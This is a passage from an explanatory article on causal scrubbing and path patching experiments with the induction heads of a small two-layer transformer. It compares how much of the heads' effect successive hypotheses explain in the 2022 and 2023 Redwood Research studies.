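| Queries only | Embeddings for the queries; full keys and values | 51% | 0.186 |
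| Keys only | The previous token, through head 0.0, for the keys; full queries and values | 79% | 0.171 |
| All three | Embeddings for the queries and values; the previous token, through head 0.0, for the keys | 35% | 0.194 |

In the joint test, the scrubbed model is closer to one whose induction heads read the wrong text than it is to the original.

The attention score contains 81 products, one for each pairing of nine query parts with nine key parts. The joint test is much stricter than the query or key test because it preserves fewer of these products. The query test keeps nine intact, since the real embedding still meets all nine real key parts. The key test also keeps nine, although its masks alter the part from head 0.0. The joint test keeps only one, the product that the textbook account relies on. Of the other 80, 16 combine a real part with one from the partner text and 64 come entirely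 from the partner text. Because both parts of those 64 come from the same passage, they can draw attention towards positions that made sense in that passage.

If the damage from the three tests simply added up, the joint score would be 20%, since the separate shortfalls are 10, 49 and 21 points. Multiplying the separate scores gives a much better estimate:

$$0.90 \times 0.51 \times 0.79 \approx 0.36$$

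The product of the three separate scores is also within two points of the joint score for each refined hypothesis in the study, the best of which recovers 91%. This is expected if corrupting each input removes the same share of the remaining benefit, whether or not the other two are corrupted. Causal scrubbing doesn't guarantee this pattern, because if the queries, keys and values had compensated for one another's errors, corrupting any one alone would have barely lowered the score, and the joint score would have been well below the product.

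The joint score of 35% is the one that applies to the mechanism as people usually describe it, in which the claims about values, keys and queries all hold at once. Someone who saw only the separate scores might have concluded that the textbook account was nearly right about values, roughly right about keys and half right about queries. Those conclusions are compatible with the joint score, because several fairly good scores can multiply to a poor one.

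### What the 35% is a share of

Chan and colleagues write, loosely, that the textbook hypothesis "only explains 35% of the loss". The percentage refers to the 0.053 difference in loss that two heads make on selected tokens in one small model. It doesn't measure in-context learning, a language model's general ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Other heads, and anything heads 1.5 and 1.6 do after tokens that aren't on the list, may also contribute to that ability.

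The 35% is an average, so it could come from full recovery on some examples and none on others, or from partial recovery on nearly all of them. It doesn't mean that the textbook mechanism accounts for 35 of every 100 predictions. Redwood Research warns that loss recovered is not very meaningful as a fraction, and uses it to help compare losses under different hypotheses.

The 0.053 gap may also not be entirely due to induction. Chan and colleagues think that these heads probably do other things as well, and the gap includes any benefit from those on the selected tokens. A hypothesis that describes only induction can't be expected to recover that benefit, so to the extent that there is any, 35% understates how well the textbook account describes induction itself.

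The baseline, on the other hand, could make the score too high. When the induction heads run entirely on an unrelated text, they copy tokens from that text, which are often bad predictions. In the joint test, the values contain embeddings from the real text, so even a head that attends to the wrong place copies something from the right passage. Because texts reuse their own vocabulary, that copy is more likely to be useful. Part of the 35% may therefore come from copying the passage's own words rather than from matching "urs" to its earlier occurrence. An experiment that kept the real values and took both the queries and the keys from the partner text would measure this part, but the study doesn't report one.

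The test is therefore better as evidence that the textbook account is incomplete than as a measure of how much the textbook path contributes. The evidence of incompleteness doesn't depend on the exact figure, because even the query test alone, which left the keys and values intact, lost about half of the heads' effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later obtained 28.2% for a similar hypothesis, using all tokens and a score in which errors can't cancel.

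The result seems not to have surprised researchers who knew induction heads well. Redwood described the experiment to some of the researchers who wrote Anthropic's 2022 paper on induction heads and asked them to guess how much of the loss it would recover. Their guesses were roughly right, according to Chan and colleagues, who had expected a similar result themselves. This is only an anecdote, since Chan and colleagues don't report the guesses or how many people made them. Still, it is consistent with the caveat in Anthropic's 2021 paper that real induction heads could be more complicated than the minimal version.

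## Five refinements and what each one added

The query scored lowest of the induction heads' three inputs in the textbook test, at 51%. In the same 2022 study, Chan and colleagues revised the hypothesis five times to find out what was missing. After each revision, they scored the queries, keys and values separately and then all together. They got most of their ideas from inspecting attention patterns and the internal activations of the scrubbed models.

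Most of the revisions reuse the method that tested head 0.0 as a previous-token head, which takes a head's attention weights from the partner text and some of its contents from the real one. Write $M = W_O W_V$ for a first-layer head's combined value and output matrix. Its scrubbed output at position $i$ is then

$$o_i = \sum_{k \in S} A'_{ik}\, M x_k \;+ \sum_{k \notin S} A'_{ik}\, M x'_k$$

Both sums run over the positions up to $i$, and primes again mark the partner text. The set $S$ contains the positions whose tokens matter under the hypothesis. The textbook test of the keys applied this formula to head 0.0 alone, with only the previous position in $S$. The refinements change what $S$ contains, include more heads, or treat some heads differently.

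### All eight first-layer heads

First-layer heads often put a good deal of attention on their own position. When they do, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explained in 2023, the output is just a linear transformation of the normalised token at that position. It adds no information about the rest of the text, but it changes the vector that represents the token in the residual stream. If head $h$ puts a share $a_h$ of its attention on its own position, and we ignore layer norm, a token with embedding $e$ reaches the second layer as roughly

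$$\Big(I + \sum_h a_h M_h\Big)\, e$$

plus whatever the heads bring from other positions. Training fitted the induction heads to this combined vector. The textbook hypothesis keeps only $e$ and loses the rest of it.

The keys have a similar problem. Head 0.0 attends most consistently to the previous token, but other heads may also put some attention there on average, and the textbook hypothesis leaves out their contribution.

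The first refinement lets all eight heads contribute through the formula above. For queries and values, $S$ contains only the current position, and for keys it contains only the previous one. The attention weights still come from the partner text, so the induction heads can't use how a first-layer head adjusts its attention to the real passage. Under this hypothesis, the induction heads depend on the usual strength of these contributions and ignore the adjustments.

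The scores were 76% for queries, 86% for keys and 97% for values. This change alone raised the joint score for all three from 35% to 62%.

Chan and colleagues kept this version of the values in every later hypothesis. The result strongly supports the textbook claim that induction heads copy the token they attend to, since 97% of the effect survives when that token is the only real information in the value. But the textbook account includes only the direct route from the token to the value, through the token's embedding, and wrongly omits the indirect route through first-layer heads that attend to the token.

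For the queries, the current token's indirect route accounted for 25 points, but 24 were still missing. This was both because the induction heads use information about other tokens and because the scrubbing was still distorting the information about the current token.

### Matching on three tokens

An induction head that compares only one token can't distinguish between earlier occurrences of that token that were followed by different tokens. Suppose a text contains "the New York Times" and later "the Duke of York was", and then reaches "New York" again. Matching on "York" alone gives "Times" and "was" equal support. A head that also compares the token before "York" can favour "Times".

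Chan and colleagues thought the heads might respond more strongly to longer matches, which they write as XAB…XA. They also thought the keys might be selective about B, so that the heads do induction only for certain continuations. Both ideas require the queries or keys to contain information about more than one token. They acknowledge that the idea of longer matches wasn't new. Anthropic's researchers had raised it in 2021.

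The second refinement therefore puts the current position and the two before it in $S$ for both queries and keys. Queries and keys also get the direct embedding of the current token from the real text. Attention weights still come from the partner text.

In the Dursley passage, the two windows look like this:

| Position | Tokens from the real text | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| First "ley" | "D", "urs", "ley" | Key |
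| Second "urs" | ".", "D", "urs" | Query |

The windows share "D" and "urs", so the induction head can match on both. It can't match on the full stop that precedes both occurrences of "Durs", because the key's window doesn't reach that far back. But the key contains "ley" itself, so the head can be selective about what it copies.

The query score rose from 76% to 87%, the key score from 86% to 91%, and the joint score from 62% to 76%. Chan and colleagues tried other combinations of positions and found that three positions for both was the smallest choice that gave nearly all of the benefit.

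The wider windows permit both longer matches and selectivity about B, so the score can't separate their effects. Attention patterns offer some support for longer matches. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, so it could supply the extra context. In their version of the three-token hypothesis, the key's window covers the three tokens before "ley" and the query's window ends at the current token, so the two windows line up completely. They too found that three tokens was the shortest window that performed well.

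Adding two tokens to each query and two to each key raised the joint score by 14 points. Some increase was expected because the scrubbed model received more of the real text. The small number of tokens needed is more informative, since the passages are up to 300 tokens long.

### Heads that attend to copies of the current token

The rest of the query's shortfall arose largely because the test did not match how three of the first-layer heads behave. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to a lesser extent 0.1, often attend almost entirely to occurrences of the current token, including those much earlier in the text. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a passage that repeats the word "Democratic". At the last occurrence, head 0.2 attends to every occurrence of the word.

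For the head's output, it makes no difference which copy it attends to. A first-layer head reads only token embeddings, and in this model its values contain no position information, so every copy of "Democratic" has the same value vector. If $e$ is that token's normalised embedding and all the attention falls on its copies, then

$$\sum_k A_{ik} M e = M e \sum_k A_{ik} = M e$$

because attention weights add up to one. The head produces exactly the same output as it would if it attended only to its own position.

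In a real text, head 0.2 can put all its attention on copies of one word, but its average attention pattern doesn't show this. Copies of a token can appear anywhere earlier in a text, so averaging over many texts spreads their share of the attention thinly across all positions. At the position in the "Democratic" example, the head's average attention is mostly on the current token, with a little on the marker that opens the text and the rest scattered over the whole sequence. From this average alone, one would conclude that the head mixes the current token with a vague summary of the passage.

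Taking the attention weights from a partner text causes the same confusion in a single run. Suppose the partner text has "bank" where the real text has "Democratic", and the head puts 30% of its attention there and 70% on copies of "bank" much earlier in the partner text. Under the three-token hypothesis, the head's scrubbed output becomes

$$0.3\, M e_{\text{Democratic}} + 0.7\, M e_{\text{bank}}$$

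In this hypothetical case, a head that was entirely consistent in both texts now contributes more information about "bank" than about "Democratic". Chan and colleagues likewise say that the average attention to matching tokens might be, for example, 0.3 even when the head attends to nothing else.

This affects the test where induction matters. Induction works only on tokens that have appeared before, so these heads always have at least one earlier copy to attend to. Chan and colleagues also report that the heads behave this way for most of the tokens on their list. This may partly explain the textbook hypothesis's low query score, because its query test took these heads' entire outputs from the partner text, including their strong signal for the wrong token.

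As in the textbook test of the keys, head 0.0 adds noise of its own wherever it strays from the previous token.

The third refinement avoids both problems by running heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 normally when the model computes the induction heads' queries and keys. These four heads run on the real text, with their own attention patterns and no restriction on positions. Everything else follows the three-token hypothesis. The query score rose to 98% and the key score to 97%, while the value score stayed at 97%. The joint score was 91%, the highest in the study.

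### Giving up five points for a more specific claim

Chan and colleagues were satisfied with the 91% score but not with the hypothesis. Half of the first layer now runs on the real text, so the hypothesis identifies these four heads as important without specifying what they do. Anything they collect from anywhere in the passage can reach the queries and keys.

In the "Democratic" passage, head 0.2 also attends from "GOP" to "Democratic" and "Party". Chan and colleagues suspect that this supports "soft induction", in which seeing A followed by B makes the model expect tokens similar to B after tokens similar to A. They add that head 0.2 may predict the next token directly from common word pairs, or pass information to other heads in the second layer. We can't tell from the 91% score whether the induction heads rely on any of this.

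The fourth refinement replaces this unrestricted access with a claim about what heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 contribute to the queries: their outputs are, for practical purposes, what they would be if each head always attended to its own position. To test this, Chan and colleagues used the rewrite that splits an activation into an estimate and an error. The estimate is $Mx_i$, the output under perfect attention to the current position. They computed it from the real text and took the error from the partner text:

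$$o_i = M x_i + \Big(\sum_k A'_{ik} M x'_k - M x'_i\Big)$$

In the example with "bank", all of the partner text's attention falls on copies of "bank". The sum is therefore $M e_{\text{bank}}$, the error is zero, and the output is exactly $M e_{\text{Democratic}}$. If 10% of that attention instead falls on the opening marker, the error is $0.1\,(M e_{\text{marker}} - M e_{\text{bank}})$. This is a small disturbance, whereas the three-token hypothesis replaced 70% of the output.

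In its appendix on the method, Redwood Research calls this more informative than setting the error to zero.

The keys and values again used the three-token hypothesis, so head 0.0's attention weights for the keys came from the partner text again. The query score was 97%, one point below its score with the four heads unconstrained. The key score returned to 91%, the value score stayed at 97%, and the joint score was 86%.

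The one-point difference in the queries is good evidence that the three heads mainly give the induction heads the identity of the current token. If head 0.2's links between "GOP" and "Democratic" mattered much for the queries, removing them should have made a larger difference. This evidence covers only induction queries on the selected examples, and the three heads may well be useful elsewhere in the model.

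The new hypothesis narrows the relevant part of the text for heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 from three tokens to one, yet the query score rises by ten points. Ordinarily, a more specific hypothesis would score lower. The three-token hypothesis included more of the real text but mixed it in the wrong proportions.

In their chapter on the parenthesis model, Chan and colleagues distinguish three ways to revise a hypothesis. Researchers can make it more comprehensive by including paths they had dismissed or forbidding some swaps they had allowed, which generally lowers the loss. They can make it more specific by narrowing what matters, which permits more swaps and generally raises the loss unless the added detail is right. They can also make it more accurate by correcting its description of what a component computes. Letting the four heads run freely made the induction hypothesis more comprehensive.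 Moving from there to the fourth refinement made it more specific and worsened the result by five points.

Whether that was a good trade is a matter of judgement. Redwood Research prefers more specific explanations, other things being equal, but its appendix doesn't define specificity or explain how to weigh it against score. The closest it comes to a rule is a tentative suggestion to limit how much a hypothesis may reduce entropy, meaning the randomness of the replacements the hypothesis permits.

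There is still a good argument for the fourth refinement. With the four heads running freely, a query or key could depend on all 300 tokens of a passage. Under the more specific hypothesis, each query and key depends on at most three tokens of the real text, and each value depends on one. That is close to an algorithm someone could write down, although it would still need the learned matrices to do the comparison. It also rules out a large class of alternatives that the 91% hypothesis allows. Redwood Research thought that with improvised tests, it would have been much harder to find such a precise hypothesis and be confident in it.

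The query score started at 51%. It rose by 25 points when the current token could also reach the query through the first-layer heads, by 11 when the window grew to three tokens, and by 10 when the test correctly accounted for the heads that attend to copies. The first and last of these gains, 35 of the 46 points, involve no token except the current one. So the textbook account was mostly right that the query encodes the current token, but wrong that this information reaches the query only through the embedding.

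This breakdown depends on the order in which the changes were made. Chan and colleagues didn't test the corrected treatment of copies with a one-token window, where it might have added more or less than 10 points. Redwood Research's summary lists the same changes in a different order, starting with the three-token match.

### When the previous-token head attends elsewhere

After the fourth refinement, the keys had the lowest separate score, at 91%. Chan and colleagues attributed much of the remaining loss to the places where head 0.0 doesn't attend to the previous token.

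For instance, if the partner text has "to" where the Dursley passage has its first "ley", the scrubbed head can attend to "ley" instead of "urs". The key then wrongly indicates that "ley" came before.

Chan and colleagues examined head 0.0's attention on ordinary text and found several regular exceptions. One involves curly apostrophes, which the tokenizer splits into two tokens. In "I've", the token "ve" skips both and attends to "I". The next word, "been" in their example, also does this to some extent. Because "I" is three positions before "ve", the three-token window excludes the word that head 0.0 attends to.

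They turned these observations into a simple classification. A position is atypical for head 0.0 if any of the following is true, and typical otherwise:

- The previous token is part of a curly apostrophe or a curly opening or closing quotation mark.
- The previous token is "a" or "an".
- The current token is "to" or a full stop.

In the fifth refinement, the hypothesis is that only this distinction matters for head 0.0's attention. The head's attention weights at each position may be replaced with those from another text only if the same position in that text is of the same kind. At the first "ley" in the Dursley passage, where the previous token is "urs", the replacement must come from a typical position, so weights from "to" are no longer allowed.

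Unlike the other four, this refinement proposes a feature of the text that determines a component's behaviour.

Applying the rule only to the keys left the queries and values at 97% and raised the keys to 94% and the joint score to 89%.

The keys had scored 97% when head 0.0 and the three copy-attending heads all ran freely. Returning to the three-token version lowered the score by six points, and a crude two-way rule about head 0.0 recovered three of them. That fits the diagnosis that head 0.0's exceptions caused a substantial part of the loss. The study reports no version that also applies the corrected treatment of heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to the keys, so it is unclear how much of the remaining three points they account for. They probably matter less to the keys than to the queries, because at "ley" they encode "ley" itself, while the induction head mainly needs information about what came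 before it.

Chan and colleagues call the classification "clearly somewhat wrong". The atypical group mixes different behaviours: after "a", head 0.0 tends to attend two positions back, while at a full stop it attends to the full stop itself more than usual. The rule still allows swaps between these cases. (One sentence in the write-up says the head attends to the previous token at "to" and full stops, but that would be typical behaviour, and the study's examples show attention to the current token.) The classification also misses many exceptions. The authors thought it would be easy to improve but left it alone for simplicity.

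### The six hypotheses compared

The table compares the textbook hypothesis with the five refinements. The last column gives the product of the separate scores for queries, keys and values. Chan and colleagues don't report these products, which are calculated from their rounded figures.

| Hypothesis | What the induction heads can use from the real text | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Product |
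|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Embeddings for queries and values; previous token through head 0.0 for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| 1. All first-layer heads | Adds the current token through all eight heads for queries and values, and the previous token through all eight for keys | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| 2. Three tokens | Widens queries and keys to the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
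| 3. Four heads run freely | Adds the full outputs of heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 4. Own token only | As 2, but heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give queries only the current token, at full strength | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| 5. Typical and atypical positions | As 4, but head 0.0's attention for keys must come from a position of the same kind | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

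Redwood Research's main post on causal scrubbing gives 86% as the headline result for the refined hypothesis, while the introduction to the detailed induction study gives 89%. Both are correct because the first figure is for the fourth refinement and the second is for the fifth, which the detailed study presents as a bonus in an appendix.

The appendix also misstates how much the fifth refinement raised the key score. Its closing comparison gives a rise from 94% to 97%, but the scores listed just above it give 94% as the new figure, and the fourth refinement had 91%, so the rise was from 91% to 94%. Multiplying the individual scores supports this correction, since a key score of 97% would imply a joint score of about 91%, while 94% implies 88%, which is closer to the reported 89%.

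Gaps of two or three points call for some caution. Chan and colleagues give standard errors for the parenthesis experiments but none for induction. The shared partner texts reduce the noise in comparisons, although the fifth refinement also needs texts that match at particular positions. They also used the scrubbed models' behaviour to decide what to change next, and they don't mention a final check on separate examples. With only six fairly coarse hypotheses, choosing changes this way is unlikely to have produced the rise from 35% to 86%, but it could have contributed to the smaller differences.

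The products come so close to the joint scores partly because attention multiplies its components. An induction head multiplies the value at each position by its attention weight there, so the effects of damaging the two should roughly multiply. Queries and keys also multiply, in the dot product that gives the attention score. If scrubbing preserves a fraction $q$ of the useful part of the query and a fraction $k$ of the useful part of the key, it preserves a fraction $qk$ of the useful part of the score. The softmax and the log loss then distort these fractions, so the argument is only approximate.

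The products give an estimate of each input's contribution to the improvement. Between the textbook hypothesis and the fourth refinement, the query score grew by a factor of 1.90, the key score by 1.15 and the value score by 1.08. The product of these factors is 2.36, close to the factor of 2.46 by which the joint score actually grew, from 35% to 86%. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, the queries account for about three quarters of the improvement.

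## The same model under a stricter score

Loss recovered compares average losses, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The 2022 study also measured it only after tokens that favour induction. In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the same model again without these two advantages. They included all of the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 held-out OpenWebText passages, and they counted every change in loss, whether up or down. The textbook hypothesis scored 28.2%, and their best refinement scored 73.5%.

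Goldowsky-Dill had also helped develop causal scrubbing, and the new paper came from Redwood too, so this was a follow-up by the same group rather than an independent replication.

### Path patching

Most of the 2022 induction experiments already amounted to path patching. This procedure feeds a real text $x_r$ to the important paths and an unrelated text $x_c$ from the same dataset to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the result should be the same as on $x_r$ alone.

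The paper illustrates this with a network that has two layer functions, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running total:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times, once for each path. Suppose $f_1$ matters but makes no use of what $f_0$ computes. Then only the path through both functions is unimportant, and the experimenter calculates

$$G_H(x_r, x_c) = f_1(f_0(x_c) + x_r) + f_0(x_r) + x_r$$

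The function $f_0$ still receives the real input where its output goes directly into the total. The textbook claim about values has the same form, where the first layer is $f_0$ and the value input of the induction heads replaces $f_1$.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues credit the basic technique to a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues, who used it to measure how one attention head affects the queries, keys or values of others. The 2023 version extends it to any set of paths.

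Full causal scrubbing can draw a different random text for each irrelevant node, whereas path patching uses the same $x_c$ for all of them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues defend using a single text with an example in which three components compute the same function $f$ and the network averages their outputs. If all three components receive $x_c$, the average is $f(x_c)$, a value the network produces in normal use, but if each receives a different text, the average mixes three unrelated values and could cause odd behaviour later in the network.

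They also consider paths that cancel. If $f_0(x)$ is roughly $-x$, then the sum of the two paths, $f_0(x) + x$, is close to zero on every text. Using the same counterfactual text for both paths preserves that cancellation, while using a separate text for each would make both look important. The 2022 induction experiments also used one counterfactual text per example, so this choice doesn't explain any difference between the two sets of results.

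### A score that counts every change

For each token, let $L_H$ be the loss with the unimportant paths patched and $L$ the original loss. The average unexplained effect, or AUE, is the mean of the absolute difference:

$$\text{AUE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|L_H - L\big|$$

The average total effect, or ATE, is the same quantity under the hypothesis that nothing matters. The score is then

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUE}}{\text{ATE}}$$

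In the general definition, the ATE comes from running the whole model on the unrelated text. For induction, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead patched only the two induction heads, as in 2022, and got an ATE of 0.702. With a score of 28.2%, the average unexplained change is therefore about 0.50.

A made-up example with two tokens shows how this differs from loss recovered:

| | Loss on token 1 | Loss on token 2 | Average |
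|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Induction heads patched | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Hypothesis under test | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Under the hypothesis, the loss is off by 1.0 on both tokens, too high on one and too low on the other. These errors cancel, so the average loss matches the original exactly and loss recovered is 100%. The AUE is 1.0 and the ATE is 2.0, so the proportion explained is 50%.

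The new score isn't always lower, because the absolute value also affects the baseline. Suppose the original losses are 1.0 and 3.0, and patching the induction heads changes them to 3.0 and 1.5. The heads help on the first token and hurt on the second, as they would if they copied the wrong word there. A hypothesis that gives losses of 1.5 and 3.0 nearly matches the original loss on the first token and matches it exactly on the second. Its average loss is 2.25, the same as with the heads patched, so it recovers 0% of the loss, but its proportion explained is 86%.

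Under the new, stricter score, a hypothesis can reach 100% only if the loss on every token stays the same, so it has to account for the cases where induction makes the prediction worse.

Cancellation is sometimes useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. A researcher looking for stored facts about animals would also find components that just favour common words. If half the prompts ask for the smaller animal instead, the effects of those components cancel in the average, and the researcher can ignore them. Web passages don't come in matched pairs, so there is no particular reason to think that errors that cancel across them are harmless. The authors recommend scores that don't allow cancellation.

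### From 28% to 55%

The paper's running example is a line from a pop song, "I missed you so bad I missed you so". The model predicts "much" after the first "so" and correctly predicts "bad" after the second.

Under the textbook hypothesis, 15 paths matter here. One goes from "bad" directly to the value input of the induction heads, and one goes from the second "so" directly to the query input. The other 13 go through head 0.0 to the key at "bad", one from each token up to and including "bad" (the excerpt begins a little earlier in the song). This key claim is looser than the 2022 version because head 0.0 runs normally on the real text and can attend to any of those 13 tokens. The 2022 test let through only the previous token and took the head's attention weights from the partner text.

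The researchers then added paths in two steps. After the second step, the paper reports only a joint score for queries and keys.

| Hypothesis | Values | Queries | Keys | Queries and keys | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | Not reported | 28.2% |
| Adds same-position paths | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 52.5% | 48.6% |
| Adds a three-token window | 86.2% | Not reported | Not reported | 59.5% | 55.2% |

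As in 2022, the first step lets the current token reach the queries and values both directly and through all eight first-layer heads. For the keys, the hypothesis now lets the token before the attended one reach them through all eight heads, and it excludes all earlier tokens.

To test this, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built spliced texts. For a query, they kept the current token from the real text, took every other token from the unrelated text, and ran the first layer on the result, so the heads recomputed their attention on the spliced text. This should avoid most of the trouble the 2022 study had with heads that attend to copies of the current token. If "Democratic" is the only real token in an unrelated text, the text will usually contain no other copy, and head 0.2 will attend to the word's own position, which gives the same output as attending to copies in the original passage.

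The value and query scores rose by 22 and 24 points, but the key score rose by less than three. The new key hypothesis gains information from seven more heads but loses all tokens before the previous one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took the small net gain as a sign that those earlier tokens matter.

They therefore widened the windows to three tokens, with the key's window ending just before the attended token. This raised the joint score from 48.6% to 55.2%.

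*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives explicit weights for a two-layer transformer that works this way. Several first-layer heads each copy a token from a fixed distance back, and a second-layer head compares the resulting windows. Each matching token adds the same amount $\beta$ to the attention score, so the attention weight before normalising grows as $e^{\beta n}$ for $n$ matches. If $\beta$ is 2, a three-token match gets about 55 times as much attention as a one-token match. These weights prove two layers are enough for the algorithm, but the Redwood model may have learned a rougher version in which head 0.6 blends several recent tokens.

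Larger trained models also favour longer matches. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measures how strongly 13 heads in unmodified language models attend to tokens that follow an earlier match, relative to their average attention at the same distance. All 13 attend more strongly after a two-token match than after a one-token match, some by a factor of about ten. In GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, different heads seem to handle one-token and longer matches. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identifies one head in the sixth layer that specialises in matches of two or more tokens and another that mostly handles shorter ones. The evidence for this division is partly a qualitative reading of each head's ten most relevant features.

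### Head 1.5 also copies without a match

The three-token hypothesis included every path that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expected induction to need, yet it left almost half of the effect unexplained. They suspected that the heads did something besides induction and looked for it in individual texts.

The researchers used a method they call path patching attribution. They fixed one real text, patched chosen paths with many unrelated texts, and averaged the change in loss at each token. They kept the sign of each change, because a rise in loss means the patched paths had been helping the model predict that token, and a fall means they had been making the prediction worse.

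One example uses a newspaper article about the musician Jon Batiste and patches the paths through head 1.5. The article mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the original model predicts "Folk" again because of induction. The patched model is worse at induction, so it has a lower loss on "Jazz".

Other changes didn't look like induction. The patched model tended to have a higher loss on later occurrences of tokens such as "Bat" (the start of "Batiste") and "Newport". In the article, the first "Batiste" follows "Jon" and the next one follows "Mr." An induction head that matches on the preceding token has nothing to match at that first "Mr.", but the earlier "Bat" would still help predict the next one.

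Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed that head 1.5 combines induction with "parroting", a heuristic that treats a token's earlier appearance as evidence that it will appear again. Some tokens, such as names already mentioned in an article, are much more likely to recur than others. Attention patterns from another text support this idea, since the head attends repeatedly to certain proper nouns, including "Brazil" and "UFC", whatever the current token is.

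A simple way to write the combined attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \text{match}(x_i, x_{j-1}) + r(x_j)$$

The first term is ordinary induction and compares the current token with the one before $j$. The second depends only on the token at $j$ and is larger for tokens that tended to recur in the training data. The softmax exponentiates the sum, so the two effects multiply. If $r$ is 2 higher for "Newport" than for "the", "Newport" gets about seven times as much attention when neither follows a match. The head then copies whatever it attends to, using the same value and output matrices whichever term raised the attention.

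Parroting needs the key to contain the identity of the token at $j$. The textbook account has no path that carries this information, since its keys describe what came before $j$, and the three-token window also ends just before $j$. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added the missing paths from the token at $j$ to the key, both directly and through the first-layer heads, for head 1.5 only. The joint score rose from 55.2% to 73.5%.

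The 18-point gain shows that head 1.5's keys depend on the attended token. Parroting could explain this, but the head might also be selective during induction, copying some tokens more readily than others after a match. The 2022 study had raised that possibility, and $r(x_j)$ in the formula would produce both effects. Only the "Batiste" and "UFC" examples suggest copying without a match, and they come from a small number of texts.

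The two induction heads in this model are therefore not simple duplicates. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a similar pair in another two-layer attention-only model. Those heads specialised in different kinds of data, and one developed several thousand training steps after the other.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that prefix matching and copying are fairly separate behaviours, because head 1.5 copies both with and without a matching prefix. A test on repeated random tokens could correctly classify head 1.5 as an induction head and still miss much of what it does on ordinary text.

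### Induction tokens and repeated tokens

To separate the two behaviours, the researchers scored the three-token hypothesis on two subsets of the data. The "induction" subset uses the same list of tokens as the 2022 study. The "repeats" subset contains tokens that had already occurred in the passage, except for the 200 most common tokens in the validation data. The percentages in the last row are calculated from the average changes in loss given in the paper.

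| | All tokens | Induction subset | Repeats subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained change (AUE) | 0.244 | 0.219 | 0.777 |
| Baseline change (ATE) | 0.432 | 0.907 | 1.444 |
| Proportion explained | 43.5% | 75.9% | 46.2% |

These figures don't match the main experiments, where the baseline for all tokens was 0.702 and the same hypothesis scored 55.2%. The most likely reason is that this comparison patches only head 1.5, the subject of that part of the paper, though the authors don't say so. A lower score for head 1.5 alone would make sense if it does more parroting than head 1.6. Either way, the percentages here can be compared with one another but not with those from the main experiments.

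The hypothesis scores much better on the induction subset than on repeats, as expected if it leaves out parroting. But its average error after induction tokens, 0.219, is only slightly smaller than its error on all tokens, 0.244. Its score is higher after induction tokens mainly because the patched paths matter more there, which makes the baseline twice as large.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report worse performance on the repeats subset. It is worse in terms of the unexplained change, which is three times as large as on all tokens, but slightly better in terms of the proportion explained. The subset also contains only cases where the right answer was a repeat, so copying could always have helped. Many of those repeats will be ordinary induction, which means the subset doesn't isolate parroting.

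The induction baseline also confirms that the oddly low 2022 losses can't be ordinary averages per selected token. If they were, the average change could be at most 0.373, but the 2023 baseline on the same list of tokens is 0.907.

### Comparing the two studies

The table sets the 2023 scores beside those in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*.

| Hypothesis | 2022: loss recovered, selected tokens | 2023: proportion explained, all tokens | Difference between the hypotheses |
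|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook values | 90% | 64.1% | None |
| Textbook queries | 51% | 48.7% | None |
| Textbook keys | 79% | 53.3% | Head 0.0 runs normally in 2023 |
| Textbook, all together | 35% | 28.2% | As for keys |
| All first-layer heads | 62% | 48.6% | Attention comes from the partner text in 2022 and from spliced texts in 2023 |
| Three-token window | 76% | 55.2% | Only the 2022 keys include the attended token |
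| Closest later versions | 86% | 73.5% | Both include the attended token in keys, but only for head 1.5 in 2023 |

The textbook hypotheses for values and queries are the same in both studies, so their lower scores must come from the new scoring method, the wider set of tokens, or both. The hypothesis about keys is looser in 2023, which should have raised its score, but the score fell by about 26 points. The new conditions must have lowered it by at least that much.

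The choice of tokens probably accounts for a large part of this. The 2022 researchers found that their scores were lower when they measured the loss on all tokens, but they gave no figures. In the 2023 subsets, which differ only in the tokens used, the three-token hypothesis scores 32 points higher on the induction list than on all tokens. Neither study reports both scores for the same hypothesis on the same tokens, so the effect of the absolute value alone is unknown.

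Parroting could explain why the keys lost so much and the queries so little. A key that leaves out the attended token can't support parroting, and this matters more when the test includes tokens where induction helps little. Corrupting the query harms parroting less, because the preference for tokens such as "UFC" depends mainly on the key. The query test on the full set of tokens would therefore preserve some of the heads' effect that would otherwise be lost.

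The value score is harder to explain. With the queries and keys intact, the heads attend to the right places and copy a slightly distorted version of the information there. The distortion may raise the loss on some tokens and lower it on others, though neither paper tests this. Such changes would largely cancel in the 2022 average and add up in the 2023 one.

In the 2022 experiment with three tokens, the key window included the attended token, so it already contained the paths that the 2023 study added last. Some of the 14-point gain could therefore have come from parroting or selective copying rather than from longer matches. In the 2023 study, the wider key window left out the attended token, and the gain was under seven points.

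One pattern from 2022 disappears. There, multiplying the separate scores for queries, keys and values gave the joint score to within two points. In 2023, the product for the textbook hypothesis is

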